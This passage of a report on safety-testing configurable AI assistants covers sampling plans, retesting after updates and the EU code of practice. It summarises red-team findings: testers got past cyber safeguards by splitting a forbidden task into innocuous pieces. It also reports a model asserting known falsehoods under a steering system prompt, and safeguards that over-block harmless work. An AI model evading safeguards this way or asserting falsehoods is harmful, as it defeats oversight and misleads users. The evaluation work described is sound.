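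A tester could instead choose configurations that are as different from each other as possible. This may well find more failures than random draws, but the formula would no longer apply, because configurations would not have equal chances of selection. Halin and colleagues included this method in their comparison, using a program that starts with random configurations and repeatedly alters the set to increase the differences.

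### Configurations or conversations

Uniform sampling gives a configuration that nobody uses the same chance of being tested as one that a million people use. A uniform sample of 300 configurations has a 3.3% chance of including the supplier's default, even if 40% of all conversations use it.

The alternative is to draw 300 conversations at random from the product's records and test the configurations they ran in. If all the configurations pass a repeatable test, at most about 1% of *conversations* take place in configurations that fail. The sample would almost certainly include the default configuration. A school that accounts for 0.05% of conversations would have only a 14% chance of being included, so if its pupils had a failing configuration, the sample would probably miss it.

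Sampling by use also depends on records that a new product doesn't have, and on customers behaving as they did before. It can miss many faults, as it did when JHipster's developers tested mainly popular configurations. Neither kind of sample accounts for a customer who deliberately looks for the configuration with the weakest protection.

An evaluator can split a sample of 300, drawing 150 configurations uniformly and 150 in proportion to use. If all of them pass, each half gives an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. Teen mode needs its own sample, because a uniform sample of 300 contains only about 33 configurations with teen mode on. If those all pass, up to 9% of teen configurations could still fail. A separate sample of 100, all passing, would reduce that to 3%.

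### A plan for the ten-setting assistant

Since each method leaves a different gap, the evaluator can combine them. The first two steps use none of the 300,000 responses.

1. List every setting, what each value does, and the constraints. Record the model version, the order of the written instructions, and anything else that the supplier can change without telling customers.
2. Analyse the ordinary code. Use a solver to prove that teen mode always leaves the sexual-content filter at High, and read the written instructions for conflicts. Fix what this finds before testing the model.
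3. Run all 48 valid combinations of the six switches, with the filters as loose as the rules allow. The switches are the settings that change what the model reads, so they get complete coverage and not just pairs.
4. Run the 20 rows of the array with the filters blocking as they would for customers.
5. Run 150 configurations drawn uniformly at random.
6. Run ten severe configurations that people have designed to fail.
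7. Keep some responses in reserve to investigate whatever looks suspicious.

| Part of the plan | Configurations | Responses each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch combinations, loosest filters | 48 | 2,500 | 120,000 |
| Array and three added configurations | 20 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Random draws | 150 | 500 | 75,000 |
| Severe configurations | 10 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| Reserve | – | – | 40,000 |

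If nothing fails, the third step rules out failure rates above about 0.28% in all 48 combinations. Where the filters only block finished answers, stricter strengths can't let through more harmful answers than the loosest ones, so the same limit on harmful answers applies at every strength. The array is for cases where that doesn't hold and for measuring over-blocking.

The random draws show that at most about 2% of configurations are bad, meaning that they fail at least 1% of the time. The draws also check the rest of the plan. If the switch combinations and the array show no problems but several random configurations fail, the failures probably come from a combination of settings that the evaluator didn't think of. These three claims each have 95% confidence, so the evaluator can be only 85% confident that all three are true, unless each one uses a stricter limit.

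The severe configurations test values that the table of settings can't list, such as the longest persona a customer may write, a persona that forbids warnings, or a conversation in a language the supplier rarely tests. Their results don't support any general claim. Results from other models can suggest which configurations to try first.

A search program can also help. Abdulkadir used one to look for *good* configurations. It tried 24 configurations on ten prompts from each of three sets, then tested the best five on all 150 prompts. It found configurations about as good as the best in the full grid, using 1,470 responses instead of 7,200. (The paper describes the saving as roughly tenfold, which is correct only for the first stage.) The same kind of search could look for high failure rates instead, to find candidates for the severe list. However, with only ten prompts per set, it would often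 be misled by chance results, and finding no high failure rates wouldn't show that there are none.

### Testing again after an update

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor ten weeks later. A 300,000-response plan would take one machine four of those weeks at eight seconds per response. An evaluator who has kept the old responses can avoid repeating some of the work, depending on what has changed.

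| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The code that combines settings | The solver's proofs, and tests of any configuration that now behaves differently |
| The classifier behind a filter | The scoring of stored answers, plus new runs where the filter can change what the model reads |
| The instructions for medical mode | Every tested configuration with medical mode on |
| The model | Every test that uses its responses |

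Medical mode is on in 16 of the 48 switch combinations, so repeating those takes 40,000 responses. A new switch that combines freely with the others would add 48 combinations and 120,000 responses. The old results still apply when the new switch is off, provided adding it hasn't changed the prompt.

After the model changes, the evaluator can run the 20-row array first with a few hundred prompts per row. A large increase in failure rates will show up quickly, and the supplier can fix it before anyone pays for the full plan. A clean result doesn't justify skipping the rest, because this short test can't rule out small increases in failure rates or failures in combinations outside the array.

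The supplier needs to draw a new random sample after each release if it has used the old one to make improvements. Otherwise the 150 sampled configurations gradually become the best-tested part of the product, and their results no longer represent the other configurations.

### Making the product easier to test

Before testing begins, a supplier can also reduce the number of combinations or make more of them behave predictably, but each way of doing this takes something away from customers.

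The simplest option is to sell presets. If the assistant came in 12 fixed configurations, the budget would allow 25,000 responses for each, and finding no failures would rule out failure rates above about 0.02% in all 12. Customers couldn't have any other combination. Presets also don't help much if customers can still write their own personas.

A supplier can instead set limits that no customer can loosen, as Google does for core harms. If the assistant's self-harm filter could never be set below Low, the number of deployable configurations would fall by a quarter, to 6,912. This would remove all 128 configurations that allowed the self-harm instructions in teen mode. But the filter might interrupt legitimate conversations at a crisis service, whose users need to talk about self-harm. A minimum strength also wouldn't stop harm that the classifier can't recognise, such as the dose given in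 the fitness coach's cheerful tone.

For that failure, the supplier could enforce the rule outside the model. A separate program could look for drug doses in every answer and add the crisis line and the advice to call a doctor, whatever the persona says. The evaluator could test the program on thousands of stored answers. If the model omitted the warning in 12% of answers and the program caught 95% of the omissions, only 0.6% of answers would reach users without it. Those omissions may be unusually hard to catch, however, because the same chatty style that displaced the warning could hide the dose from the program. If the program caught only half of them, the rate would be 6%. It would also slow the assistant and sometimes make it break character to add an unnecessary warning.

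Anthropic enforces limits on Claude Fable 5.1 from outside the model, on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything related to cyberattacks to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and acknowledges that the system still blocks some harmless requests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the safeguards lowered the model's score by 5.1 percentage points on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

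Anthropic's tests also show the remaining gap. Outside testers spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards. In ten sessions, they got useful material by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that looked harmless. In four of those sessions, they eventually built a working exploit with help from a weaker model. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall goal.

The fourth option is to test each configuration before a customer first activates it. Only this option covers the customer's actual persona. At 2,500 responses and eight seconds per response, the test would take almost six hours on one machine or about four minutes on 80. Customers would have to wait for the test, and someone would have to pay for it. Even if none of 2,500 different prompts produced a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.12%.

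A later change of model would require even more testing. If 400 customers each had their own configuration, the supplier would need a million responses, more than three times the whole budget, before all of them could switch to the new model. It could move customers over gradually as their tests finish, but it would have to keep the old model running in the meantime.

### Two products with the same weights

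Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show what a leading supplier currently tests and reports when it sells one model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and is available only to approved users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released on 9 November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two models differ only in their safeguards.

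In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic states which configuration it used in each group of tests.

| Tests of version 5.1 | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Mythos, with all safeguards off |
| Resistance to attempts to get around the cyber safeguards | Fable, with safeguards on |
| Answers to harmful requests | The shared model without the extra production safeguards, once with no system prompt and once with the prompt from Anthropic's own chat service |
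| Behaviour of the complete system | Fable with all classifiers and fallback models; Mythos with all classifiers except those for cybersecurity, and no fallback |

This is more informative than a single score for "the model". Turning the safeguards off for the first group gives an upper estimate of what the model can do, which is the right case to test if the safeguards might fail. But Anthropic didn't report Fable's results on those tests. It reasoned that because the classifiers had stepped in on every cyber capability evaluation it tried, Fable would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, which takes over when they do. That inference is sensible for requests the classifiers catch, but it doesn't apply to the attacks that evade them by splitting up a task.

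The results for harmful requests show how much a system prompt can matter. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests with no system prompt and 99.53% with the chat service's prompt. Its failure rate therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, by a factor of about 11. The ranking of models also changed. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5 without a prompt, where Opus 5 scored 96.34%, but better on the chat service, where Opus 5 scored 98.54%. Anyone who compared the two models in only one of these settings could have chosen the wrong model for the other.

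Customers who build on the model usually write their own system prompts, so neither column describes their products. They also cannot assume that their failure rate lies between the two, because a customer's prompt can evidently make some behaviour worse than no prompt at all. In a separate test of honesty, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a system prompt steered it that way.

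Anthropic also tested the complete system, including the switch to another model after a block, in about 720 simulated investigations, compared with about 4,100 in the main version of the audit, which had no fallbacks. The fallbacks made several scores slightly worse because the replacement model was less well aligned, although it was less capable of causing serious harm. So a safeguard that replaces an answer can't be treated like a filter that only removes one. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests happened on the fallback model.

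The names can obscure which configuration produced a result. Depending on the part of the system card, "Mythos 5.1" can mean the model with no safeguards, the model with every classifier except the cyber ones, or, in the chapter on harmful requests, the model used through the API with no system prompt. Anthropic explains the usage each time, but someone who copies a Mythos score into a comparison table may leave out the explanation. Separate programmes also relax the biology and cyber safeguards for approved users. If a customer can join one without the other, the two product names cover four combinations of safeguards.

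The interface was another setting that affected outside evaluators' tests of the earlier Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the same safeguard produced a refusal through the API, while the coding tool Claude Code passed the task to Opus 4.8 and noted the change only in a separate log. Some evaluators excluded the replacement model's answers to measure Fable itself, and others included them to measure what customers would get. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't comparable. Mythos 5 wasn't publicly available, so independent evaluators couldn't check it.

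### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice gives suppliers one way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission explains that the code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, limit it to models and exclude the AI systems built from them. They still ask suppliers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture and other software that a model may become part of, because these can affect how well safeguards work. A supplier that offers an adjustable filter can certainly foresee that customers will adjust it, but will find it much harder to foresee what a customer will write in a persona.

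The code also has two levels of testing, like a short retest followed by a full one. Suppliers carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market and again when specified conditions arise. In between, they run lighter tests at trigger points that they define and justify themselves. A trigger can be a date, an amount of computing power, or a change in who can access the model or in what the model can use. A supplier could therefore choose to test again when it launches a new browsing switch or opens a less restricted version to more customers. It needn't repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so it has to judge whether results from the old configuration still apply.

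Suppliers submit a report on each model to the EU's AI Office before release and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The report must include the system prompts for all of the supplier's own AI systems that use the model, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. This requirement matters for written settings, and GovAI suggests checking that the submitted prompts are the ones in use by comparing them with prompts that outsiders have extracted.

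None of these provisions specifies how many configurations to test or how to choose them. The rule on system prompts would help a regulator see what text a supplier's own chat service adds to each request and ask whether the tests included it. The rule covers only the supplier's own systems, so it wouldn't apply to the fitness coach, whose persona the customer wrote.
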